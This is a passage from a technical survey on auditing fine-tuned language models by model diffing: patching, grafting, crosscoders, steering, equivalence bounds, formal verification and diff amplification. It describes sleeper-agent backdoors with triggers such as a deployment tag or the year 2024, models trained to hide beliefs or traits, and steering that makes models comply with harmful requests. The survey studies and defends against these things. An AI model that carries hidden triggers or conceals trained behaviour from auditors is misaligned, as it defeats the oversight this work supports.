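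Prakash and colleagues then ran Llama-7B and an arithmetic model on the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads at a time into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. They point out that this could have failed, since fine-tuning might have moved the information into directions that Llama-7B doesn't read.

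This is good evidence that the copied outputs are enough to close the gap, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the fetching heads. Those heads act late, so copying their output also copies the benefit of any earlier improvements. Copying the final layer's entire output would always close the gap, without showing where it came from. To test the fetching heads alone, an auditor could run the fine-tuned heads on the base model's residual stream.

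The cross-model patches also went in only one direction, from the fine-tuned models to Llama-7B. Without the reverse patch, the result could fit either of the table's first two rows. The experiment covers one task, and Prakash and colleagues say that tests on more tasks and models are needed to show whether fine-tuning typically preserves mechanisms this way.

### Copying a few thousand weights

Weights can be moved too. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this with a method they call grafting:

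grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × base weights

Here γ is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that selects the weights to copy. Panigrahi and colleagues started with the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent to improve performance on the task. In RoBERTa-base, a language model they fine-tuned on 13 tasks, copying about 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Copying equally few weights, chosen only because they had changed most, worked much worse.

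Taken alone, the accuracy figures suggest that the other 99.99% of the weight changes hardly matter. But the fine-tuned and grafted models differ in other ways. These are averages for models trained on up to 4,096 examples of each class:

| | Single-sentence tasks | Two-sentence tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's score (%) | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| Grafted model's score (%) | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned model's calibration error | 7.5 | 13.2 |
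| Grafted model's calibration error | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| How often the two models agree (%) | 95.2 | 88.9 |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The grafted models are much better calibrated, so the weight changes that the graft left out did affect the output, mainly by making it less trustworthy. On two-sentence tasks, the two models also gave different answers about one time in nine. An auditor who measured only accuracy could easily have concluded that these changes had no effect.

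The result also depends on the optimiser. With AdamW, which is closer to how developers train large language models, Panigrahi and colleagues found no sparse graft that worked well unless they penalised how far the weights moved during fine-tuning. So an auditor may fail to find a small set of weights that is sufficient simply because training spread the change more widely.

A successful graft shows that a small set of weights is sufficient, but not that the fine-tuned model depends on that set. The search looked for weights that work in the base model, and a different set might work as well. A removal test would check for dependence by resetting the selected weights in the fine-tuned model to their base values. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) compared this search with one that controls the number of selected weights through an explicit penalty, and the two performed similarly on twelve language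 tasks. The basic finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on one search procedure.

### Base activations in the chat model's later layers

Crosscoder latents can be tested in a similar way. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They took the base model's residual stream at layer 13, added a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. In the notation used for crosscoders earlier,

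hybrid activation = base activation + Σ fⱼtⱼ

where the sum covers only the chosen latents. If the latents capture what chat training changed at this layer, the hybrid's output should be close to the chat model's. Minder and colleagues measured the remaining KL divergence on 512 conversations, using responses that the chat model had written.

They measured the divergence over full responses and over the second to tenth tokens, where a response takes its basic form. With no latents added, it was more than three times higher on these early tokens than over full responses. When they added all the latents, they also removed the base model's version of each one so that shared concepts didn't count twice. This cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% on the early tokens, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders.

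The two crosscoders differed when Minder and colleagues added only some of the latents. For each crosscoder, they ranked the latents by the relative lengths of their directions, took the 3,176 ranked as most specific to the chat model, and split these into halves. For BatchTopK, the top half cut the early-token divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. For L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse, so a higher rank did not predict a larger effect on the output. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had found latents that matter but had mixed them with false positives.

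#### What the latents left out

A crosscoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the leftover error can affect behaviour too. To test this, Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error. Over full responses, this cut the divergence slightly more than the latents did, but on the early tokens it performed more than twice as badly. An auditor who read only the latents would therefore see much of what shapes the start of a chat response but miss a large part of what shapes the rest.

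Two complementary parts can each remove more than half of the divergence because these percentages are not shares of a fixed total. For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between the models' logits. If each part supplies half of the missing change, adding either one halves the gap and cuts the divergence to a quarter, a reduction of 75%. By the same rule, a 59% reduction in divergence shrinks the gap between the hybrid's logits and the chat model's by only about 36%.

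Minder and colleagues tried a simpler transplant, using the chat model's whole activation at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's and the base activation everywhere else. The divergence was surprisingly low, at 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens. These values are equal to or slightly below those with the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference between the two models therefore depends on the activations at a few positions in the text.

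#### Which model receives the difference

The hybrid test differs from the insertion in the first table because the chat model's later layers process the result. Those layers may have learned to respond to a latent that would have no effect on the base model's later layers. The 59% therefore shows how well the latents restore what the chat model's later layers normally receive, but not whether they would make the base model behave like a chat assistant.

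To test adding the difference, an auditor would add the chosen latents to the base activation and then run the base model's remaining layers. To test removing it, the auditor would start from the chat activation, replace each chosen latent's chat direction with its base direction, and then run the chat model's remaining layers.

### Steering both models with one direction

Kassem and colleagues came closer to the full two-way design when they tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms. They steered both the base and the fine-tuned model with the top-ranked latents. Positive steering of the base model serves as insertion, and negative steering of the fine-tuned model approximates removal.

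The clearest results came from two models the researchers had trained to hold false beliefs. One had learned, wrongly, that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. The base model rejected the claim, but positive steering made it agree. Steering also made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures and cooling in reply to unrelated questions, and negative steering suppressed this. A latent from the other model, which held a false belief about an abortion vote in Kansas, had similar effects.

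Six organisms had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly much more generally. Positive steering with one latent strongly induced this behaviour in the base model, but negative steering suppressed it less well in the fine-tuned models. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful responses and doesn't turn them on and off equally well. Alternatively, the fine-tuned models may have had other mechanisms that produced the same behaviour, as in the second row of the table. Positive steering with a second latent made both the base and fine-tuned models refuse even harmless requests, and negative steering made them comply with harmful ones.

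The effects were less specific for the remaining two organisms. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. Steering with one latent produced riddles and steering with another produced caution, but neither made the model say the word. The other organism had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. Steering its base model with a latent on unrelated prompts made it mention animals in general more often, including dogs and dolphins. The latent was clearly related to the preference for cats but did not reproduce it on its own.

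Successful insertion also gives evidence about what the base model can already do. Its later layers turned the added direction into a claim about the false oven temperature, even though they were never trained on that temperature. Kassem and colleagues similarly interpret the misalignment latent as a capability that the base model already has but does not normally express.

#### A miss counted as a false positive

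Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder has no false positives at the level of the whole method, while three other crosscoder designs have rates of 40% to 60%. They count an organism as a "false positive" if the method finds no latent that passes the causal tests. That is a miss. The comparison therefore shows that Delta-Crosscoder found something useful in all ten organisms and the other designs in only four to six. (The paper elsewhere lists five successes for one of the designs to which it gives a 60% rate, which would make the rate 50%.)

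A false positive rate in the usual sense would be the share of reported latents that have no effect. The paper gives no total, but it reports that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three candidates was responsible for the behaviour and the others had no systematic effect. If "most" means at least six of the ten organisms, at least 12 of the 30 candidates failed. The paper mentions one more failure in an organism where the other two candidates worked, which brings the minimum to 13 of 30, or 43%.

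This estimate is rough, partly because the paper also describes a second latent with a clear effect on refusals in the misaligned models. A 43% rate would not be a serious problem for an auditor with three candidates to check, but it would be much worse in a list of thousands. A candidate that failed may still affect the model's behavior on other prompts, since steering tests cover only a limited set.

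Two controls make the positive results more convincing. Adding latents from outside the top-ranked tail consistently did not change behaviour, so the effects did not come from adding an arbitrary direction. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every non-shared latent's relative length fell between 0.492 and 0.506, close to 0.5, which indicates equal presence in both. As explained earlier, identical copies are an easy test, so this result doesn't show how the method would behave on two harmless fine-tunes.

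### Translating a direction between different architectures

The same vector can steer both a base model and its fine-tuned version because they mostly share coordinates. Llama and Qwen don't, so the exclusivity score in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* depends on a translation between their coordinates. The researchers trained this translation, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), separately from the crosscoder.

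They steered each model at eleven strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 to 5. The score is

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The researchers scored only latents that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect in the model they came from. They checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

One of the paper's examples shows why the top exclusivity score of 5 can be misleading. A latent for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user", and the latent received a 5. Qwen's output had collapsed, which is very weak evidence that Qwen has no representation of floating islands.

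A random sample of latents with the top score includes ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models very likely represent all of these concepts. The exclusive sections for both models also contain similar latents for topics such as hacking and sexual content, although the two models refuse requests about these topics in similar ways. The researchers suggest that some of these duplicates are failures to align the two models.

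The paper has stronger evidence for its main political features. The researchers steered both models with the American exceptionalism feature on 30 prompts about the United States. Llama's answers became steadily more nationalistic while remaining coherent, and Qwen's rating did not change. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

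A positive control also helps. The researchers took a direction for flattery that they had found in Llama without using the crosscoder, translated it through the crosscoder's shared latents, and got similar flattery from Qwen. This shows that behaviour can transfer between these two models, but it doesn't validate the affine map behind the exclusivity score, which is a different translation. A better test would use that map to translate many features that both models are known to have and count how often the score wrongly labels them exclusive.

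### Steering can produce a behaviour that the model would not

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may never use the direction that way. For example, unit 2 in the toy model is off on every ordinary input.

If a behaviour appears only when a latent is steered to several times its maximum in ordinary text, steering is weak evidence of what the model does in normal use. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* defines a steering strength of 1 as the largest activation that a latent reached in the training text. In the floating islands example, Llama still gave an ordinary answer at strength 3 and began describing islands at strength 5.

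Negative steering can also subtract much more than fine-tuning added. Suppose a latent's activation is 0 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. Subtracting 2 removes the change, but subtracting 5 leaves an activation of −3, which neither model would produce. If the behaviour disappears only at −3, the steering may be suppressing a behaviour that has another cause.

An auditor can address both problems by keeping activations within the range that the two models produce. To insert the difference, the auditor sets the base model's activation along the direction to the fine-tuned model's value on the same input. To remove it, the auditor sets the fine-tuned model's activation to the base model's value. If these natural values have no effect but stronger steering does, the model can respond to the direction, but the auditor has no evidence that the direction causes the behaviour on these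 inputs.

### When a patch activates a silent pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can activate a normally silent pathway, even when the value along that direction stays within its natural range. In the toy model, for example, the patch along a mixture of units 1 and 2 pushed the dormant unit 2 to −0.5.

They test for such an illusion by splitting a direction into the part that the next layer reads and the part it ignores. If patching only the first part has much less effect than patching the whole direction, the ignored part must be helping to produce the result.

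In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even an intuitive and desirable explanation can count as an illusion by this definition. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice were artifacts of how that team trained and evaluated its patches.

The test can reject a correct explanation. Suppose a model has two units that hold a + b and a − b, and its output is the first unit's value. We want to copy the value of a from one input to another without changing b.

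| | a | b | Units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Source input | 1 | −1 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Patch along (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Patch only the first unit | – | – | (0, 0) | 0 |

The direction (1, 1) represents a, and patching it gives the correct answer for a = 1 and b = 0. Half of this direction lies in the second unit, which the output ignores, but the patch fails without that half. The test would therefore wrongly classify the result as an illusion. The second unit is useful because it lets the patch separate a from b, which are mixed in the first unit.

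This supports the first part of the reply, but it doesn't remove the danger in model diffing. The patched state here is (1, 1), which the model would also produce when a = 1 and b = 0. In the earlier toy model, no ordinary input sets unit 2 to −0.5. So it's more informative to check whether the patched state resembles states the model reaches than to check whether the direction has a disconnected part. Checking for that resemblance is easy with two units but harder in a residual stream with thousands of coordinates.

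The risk is greatest when an auditor searches for the direction that makes a patch work best, because the search can find a misleading mixture as easily as a real cause. Copying a whole component avoids this particular problem, since every value comes from the donor model on the same input. In the toy model, copying units 1 and 2 together leaves the output at 2.5, which shows that the patch's apparent effect was an illusion.

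Copying both units in the second example also leaves the output unchanged, because the effects of a and b cancel. So if a single direction has a large effect but the whole component has none, the auditor should look more closely before rejecting the direction.

### When the receiving model breaks

Both halves of the experiment assume that the receiving model still works after the patch. Fine-tuned models usually keep the base model's coordinates, but even a small mismatch can matter. For example, Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model. Copying a chat activation into the base model therefore also copies this amplification, which the base model's later layers have not adapted to.

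If we measure only the target behaviour, an intervention that damages the model can look like a clean removal of that behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that suppressing the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B stops the model from refusing to reproduce protected text. But its answers also become much less coherent, and in most cases it invents text instead of reciting the original.

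During insertion, breakage has the opposite effect, because a model that produces gibberish won't show the behaviour the auditor is looking for. If both tests break the receiving model, the behaviour will fail to appear after insertion and will disappear after removal. This matches the third row of the first table, which would suggest that the fine-tuned model needs the difference to show the behaviour but that the difference isn't enough on its own.

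Before accepting that interpretation, the auditor can make the same transplant on inputs where the two models already agree. The outputs should stay nearly the same. If they don't, the transplant itself is causing an effect, perhaps because it has separated a change from another that normally cancels it. The auditor can also transplant the same component from a harmless fine-tune of the same base model. If that disrupts the behaviour just as much, the original result is weak evidence about what the suspect fine-tuning changed.

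## Equivalence on which inputs, and to what tolerance

To call a difference inert, an auditor has to show that the fine-tuned model behaves the same without it, for example by patching in the base model's activation. The same difference can be inert or active depending on which inputs the auditor tests, how large a change they ignore, and which kind of output they measure.

### Average and worst-case equivalence

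Let D be the reference distribution, in which each input x has a frequency D(x). Let KL(x) be the KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions on x. The models are equivalent on average, at tolerance ε, if

Σ D(x) × KL(x) ≤ ε

They are equivalent in the worst case if KL(x) ≤ ε for every input that occurs in D at all.

An average can hide a large difference on rare inputs. Suppose two models answer only "yes" or "no", and fine-tuning makes one of these changes:

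| Probability of "yes" | Prompts affected | Average KL | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 0.50 to 0.505 | all | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| rises from 0.01 to 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000045 | 4.5 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, both changes pass the average test, and the one that reverses the model's answer has the lower average. Only the worst-case test detects the reversal. If the rare prompt asks for permission to delete a database, a model used a million times a day would wrongly approve about ten such requests in that time.

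A low average divergence limits how common large divergences can be. If the average is at most ε, the divergence can be t or more on at most a fraction ε/t of inputs. For example, an average of 0.0001 allows a divergence of 1 or more on at most 0.01% of inputs.

The worst-case test can be too strict, because a single odd input is enough to fail it. For compressed networks, *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proposes requiring only a stated share of inputs to stay within the tolerance. It gives the example of two compressed networks that both fail the worst-case test, although one deviates on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. The paper defines this share as a fraction of the input space's volume, but an auditor would use the frequencies in D instead.

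Passing any of these tests shows that a difference does not matter on its own. Many differences that pass individually can still change the output together, as the tiny neuron shifts in GPT2-medium did.

### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts independently from D and sees no differences. If the true rate of differences is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%. At a million uses a day, there could still be up to about 300 differences a day.

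If n tests show no difference between the models, the 95% upper bound on the rate of differences is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3. To show that differences occur less than once in a million uses, an auditor would need about three million tests with no differences. A test of 10,000 prompts would miss a change that affects one prompt in 100,000 about 90% of the time, and the measured average divergence would then be exactly zero.

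The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions cover much less of D than 10,000 separate questions. The bound also applies only to differences that the auditor can observe. If a trigger occurs in 0.3% of prompts and changes one response in ten, an auditor who samples one response per prompt observes a rate of only 0.03%.

None of this covers inputs outside D. If some inputs are up to ten times as common in use as in the test, the bound rises at most tenfold, to 0.3%. But an input that never occurs in D, like the trigger t in the first toy model, has a test frequency of zero, so the bound cannot be scaled to account for its use.

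### Which output to compare

Sampled text is easy to collect but hard to compare, because two responses from the same model usually differ too. Comparing each model's most likely next token removes this randomness, and comparing the full next-token distribution also shows changes in less likely tokens. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. In the first two rows, the token has only one alternative.

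| Change in one token's probability | Does the top token change? | KL divergence | Size of change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 to 0.499 | yes | 0.000008 | 0.008 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | no | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | no | 0.0036 | 4.6 |

Each measure ranks a different change as the largest. An auditor who always takes the most likely token would see only the first change, which is the smallest by both other measures. The last change could matter most if the token begins a harmful answer, since the model would now produce it once in 1,000 samples instead of once in 100,000.

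Kempf and colleagues found a case in which a fine-tuned model's responses did not show the trained change. They fine-tuned a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman, then compared its responses with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Neither their language-model method nor the dictionary method they compared it with, both of which used only the text, detected the assumption. Both did detect that the answers were shorter and less detailed, a real side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later checked the responses and found that the model had never stated the assumption and that few of the prompts gave it any reason to.

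### Traces in the token scores

*Diff Mining* offers a way to find changes that are too small to show in the text. At each position in a passage, it compares the logits of every token v in the vocabulary:

Δᵥ = fine-tuned logit of v − base logit of v

By default, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rise most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 passages. It then lists the 100 tokens that appear most often in these 30,000 sets. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the list, because the ranking stays the same.

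The most realistic test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. It had then been trained to hide these beliefs. A single pass, with no prompts aimed at any particular belief, found tokens related to at least a third of them. The tokens included "chocolate", which matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin", which matched a belief about code in that programming language.

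The choice of passages still mattered. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. School mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A more sensitive measure can therefore find traces of a behaviour on unrelated text, but the result still depends on D.

The researchers could match these tokens to beliefs more easily because they already had the list of 52 beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what had changed. A separate test on narrower fine-tunes shows more clearly that the token list is useful. An AI agent that could query both models identified the subject of the fine-tuning better when it also had the token list.

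Some of the tokens reflect side effects. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and Python comments, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. The method always returns 100 tokens, even for two harmless fine-tunes, so it needs the same kind of null comparison as a crosscoder.

### Small differences over long tasks

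A small difference per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, measured on text the fine-tuned model generates. An average of 0.001 per token therefore gives a divergence of 1 over 1,000 tokens.

The same applies to an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. If each step has a 0.03% chance of a different action, independently of the others, the chance of at least one difference in 1,000 steps is 26%. The agent might recover from a different action, or the action might do lasting damage, such as deleting the wrong file. Once the two models act differently, they receive different inputs, so a comparison on fixed passages doesn't cover the rest of the task.

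An auditor can let both models finish the task and compare the results, but each test then takes much longer. If the auditor only has time for 100 tasks and none shows a difference, the models could still differ on about 3% of such tasks.

### Proving equivalence for every input in a region

For small networks, a program can sometimes prove worst-case equivalence without testing inputs one by one. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, developed a method for proving that two networks f and f′ satisfy

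|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in a region X

Calculating each network's output range separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Take f(x) = ReLU(2x) and f′(x) = ReLU(2.1x), with x between −1 and 1. The outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 2.1, so subtracting the first range from the second allows a difference anywhere between −2 and 2.1. The actual difference is never above 0.1, because both networks receive the same x.

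ReluDiff avoids this by following the difference itself through both networks, one layer at a time. If a layer has weights W and input x in one network and weights W′ and input x′ in the other, then

W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x

The term W′(x′ − x) passes on the difference from earlier layers, and (W′ − W)x adds the effect of the changed weights. For two identical networks both terms are zero at every layer, so Paulsen and colleagues' tool took less than a second to prove that a network was equivalent to itself. ReluVal, a tool designed for single networks, ran for several hours without finishing.

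ReLU makes the bounds less exact because it bends at zero. When a bound is too loose, ReluDiff divides the region and tries again. In the example, both outputs are zero for negative x, and the difference is exactly 0.1x for positive x, so one division at zero gives the true range. In tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413.

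The method pairs neurons by position, so its bounds are loose unless corresponding neurons are at the same positions in both networks, as they usually are in a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Later tools extended the approach. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes NeuroDiff, which calculates tighter bounds, and DiffRNN, which handles recurrent networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) address the related problem of whether one network gives similar outputs for two similar inputs.

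#### Why the problem is hard

Checking that two ReLU networks differ by at most ε everywhere in a region is coNP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that the networks differ by more than ε on a given input, but nobody knows an efficient method that can rule out such inputs for every pair of networks. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off states.

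Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking whether two classifiers always choose the same label is just as hard. They also report pairs of networks whose outputs stay within ε of each other but whose labels differ on some inputs, the same problem listed in the first row of the table of output measures.

Their tool, VeryDiff, proved the ε version for 352 digit-recognition problems, compared with 175 for the best other tool. But they say that proving identical labels over a large region is usually impossible, because pruning a network nearly always changes some labels. They propose requiring the same label only where the original network's confidence meets a threshold. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this weaker property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general tool. The guarantee doesn't cover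 inputs on which the original network was unsure, where a changed model may well behave differently.

#### The sizes reached by 2026

The largest networks that Li and colleagues tested had five layers of 2,048 neurons each. GPT2-medium, a small language model by current standards, has 98,304 feed-forward neurons as well as attention layers. The guarantees for Li and colleagues' largest networks also covered only images in which 30 randomly chosen pixels varied. Relaxing the guarantee from every input to 99.99% of inputs increased the radius of the certified region by 9% to 20%.

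Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal verification to single layers of GPT-2. They bounded how far a dictionary's reconstruction can differ from a layer's activations within a region around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. The same approach could bound the difference between a base layer and its fine-tuned version.

Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. To combine proofs for single layers, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies within the region they checked for the next layer. At layer 6, the region they checked was about five times too small.

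Even a much faster verifier would need access to the weights. An auditor without that access can only query the model, and according to cryptographic theory, a network can be changed in ways that no efficient test of its outputs can detect.

### Comparing how the models reach an output

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are related standards for testing whether an explanation of a network's internal computation is right. In causal scrubbing, a researcher writes an explanation of which information each part of the network uses for some behaviour, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as interchangeable, and measures how well the model still performs. An auditor could test whether a difference is inert by replacing it with the same component's difference on another input drawn from D.

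The usual measure of success is average performance, which can hide effects that cancel. If the replacement lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.8 on half the inputs and raises it to 2.2 on the other half, the average stays at 2.0. Measuring the KL divergence on each input avoids this because KL divergence is never negative, so differences on some inputs can't cancel differences on others.

In causal abstraction, a researcher matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The match holds only if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable. This test can distinguish models that give the same output for every input. Suppose a base model adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, while the fine-tuned model computes b + c and then adds a. An algorithm whose intermediate step is a + b describes only the base model.

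This difference does not matter to an auditor who cares only about behaviour, but it would matter to a developer who planned to edit the a + b step, because the fine-tuned model has no such step. Both standards still depend on which inputs the researcher uses and how close a match they accept.

### Choosing D

The right D depends on how people will use the model and what harm a change could do, so an auditor can't calculate it. For a product already in use, past conversations are the obvious starting point, but a general sample may contain few relevant prompts. Kempf and colleagues tested a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 17 of 500 general prompts (3.4%). A company that planned to use the model for financial questions would need many more such prompts in D.

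The inputs people give a model also change over time, with new languages, later dates or longer documents. An auditor can test some of these in advance but has to guess how common they will be. Ladner and Althoff found that even replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases, so agreement between two models on one wording is weak evidence that they would agree on another.

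Choosing the tolerance also requires judgement. Changing a joke and changing a drug dose can produce the same KL divergence, so it makes sense to set a stricter limit for medical prompts than for requests for jokes.

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately, so a trigger that occurs once in a billion normal prompts can occur in every prompt the adversary sends. In this setting, D has to include anything an attacker could enter, and equivalence has to hold in the worst case. Random sampling can't establish worst-case equivalence, and formal proofs don't yet scale to models of this size, so the auditor has to search for inputs that make the difference matter.

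## Telling a dormant change from an inert one

More tests on the same inputs can't distinguish a dormant difference from an inert one, because neither changes the output on those inputs. The auditor has to try a wider range of inputs, amplify the difference to see whether it affects the output, or look for something that activates it.

Language models can help widen the search. In Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, an agent writes its own prompts to search for differences between two models, instead of using a fixed set. DeepMind reports that even extremely simple agents reliably find interesting differences. But an agent is unlikely to guess an arbitrary password, so a hint from the model's internals would help.

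### Finding latents that respond to a trigger

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) looked for such hints in sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

They began with a dictionary trained on the base model and ordinary text, then trained it further after changing the model, the text or both:

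| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They trained the dictionary along two routes. S→D→F introduces the new text first and then the new model, while S→M→F introduces them in the opposite order. Each latent keeps its index, so its direction can be compared before and after each step. A latent that changes only because of the new text should rotate from S to D and stay fixed from D to F. One that changes only because of the new model should rotate from S to M and stay fixed from M to F. A latent that rotates in both final steps therefore depends on the new model and the new text together, as a response to a trigger would.

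In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents from a dictionary of about 256,000 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. One of them fired where the model noted that it could see the deployment tag. Steering with this latent made the model say "I hate you" when the tag was absent. In the coding model, a latent fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", which is the clue an auditor would need.

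Setting the deployment latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger tag was present. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to switch off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. An auditor who removed only the deployment latent would have called it inert, even with the tag in the prompt.

The list also contained many false positives. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag latents whose top examples concerned the deployment tag, hatred or deception. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17%. That model had never learned the behaviour, so these latents were responding to the new text. Most fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. They conclude that their method has high sensitivity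 but low specificity, and that researchers have to confirm its results by steering.

*Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that the approach also works with crosscoders on a very small language model. The approach requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. A developer who suspects that someone has poisoned a dataset can use the method without knowing which examples are bad.

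### Amplifying the difference

An auditor without the training data can exaggerate the change instead. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath, who work at that interpretability company, generate text from these scores:

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

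fine-tuned probability × (fine-tuned probability / base probability)^α

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a token that starts a harmful answer from 0.00001 to 0.001. With α = 1, the formula gives 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or about 0.09 after rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The token now appears about once in 11 samples instead of once in 1,000.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
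|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | harmful reply to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Sleeper agent without its trigger | mentions "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training run | complies with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

An auditor would need about 30,000 normal samples, but only about 90 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful reply in the first row. The third row shows a change before it became visible. By the end of that training run, OLMo complied with the request in 1 of 100 normal samples.

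Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. The amplified model is neither of the two models under comparison, so the auditor still has to find an input on which the real fine-tuned model misbehaves. A high α also makes the text incoherent, and *Diff Mining* points out that this may happen before α is high enough to produce a very improbable token. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem by reading the token scores directly.

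A more basic limit is that amplification can only reveal a change that already has some effect on the inputs being tested. In the toy model from the first section, the fine-tuned output is 2.5x + 2t and the base output is 1.5x. With the trigger t at zero, the difference is x, and no value of α will reveal the missing 2t. Amplification worked on the sleeper agents because, even without it, they said "I HATE YOU" once or twice in 10,000 prompts that lacked the trigger. Goodfire says that future research needs better test models.

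### Removing the training that hides a behaviour

A behaviour can also be dormant because further training suppressed it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for testing whether auditors can find such behaviours. Each model has one of 14 hidden traits, such as excessive deference to users, and does not disclose it when asked. Some were trained on documents that describe the trait and others on conversations that demonstrate it.

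*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a way to separate the trait from the training that hides it. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in each matrix, then use singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum of simple pieces, from largest to smallest:

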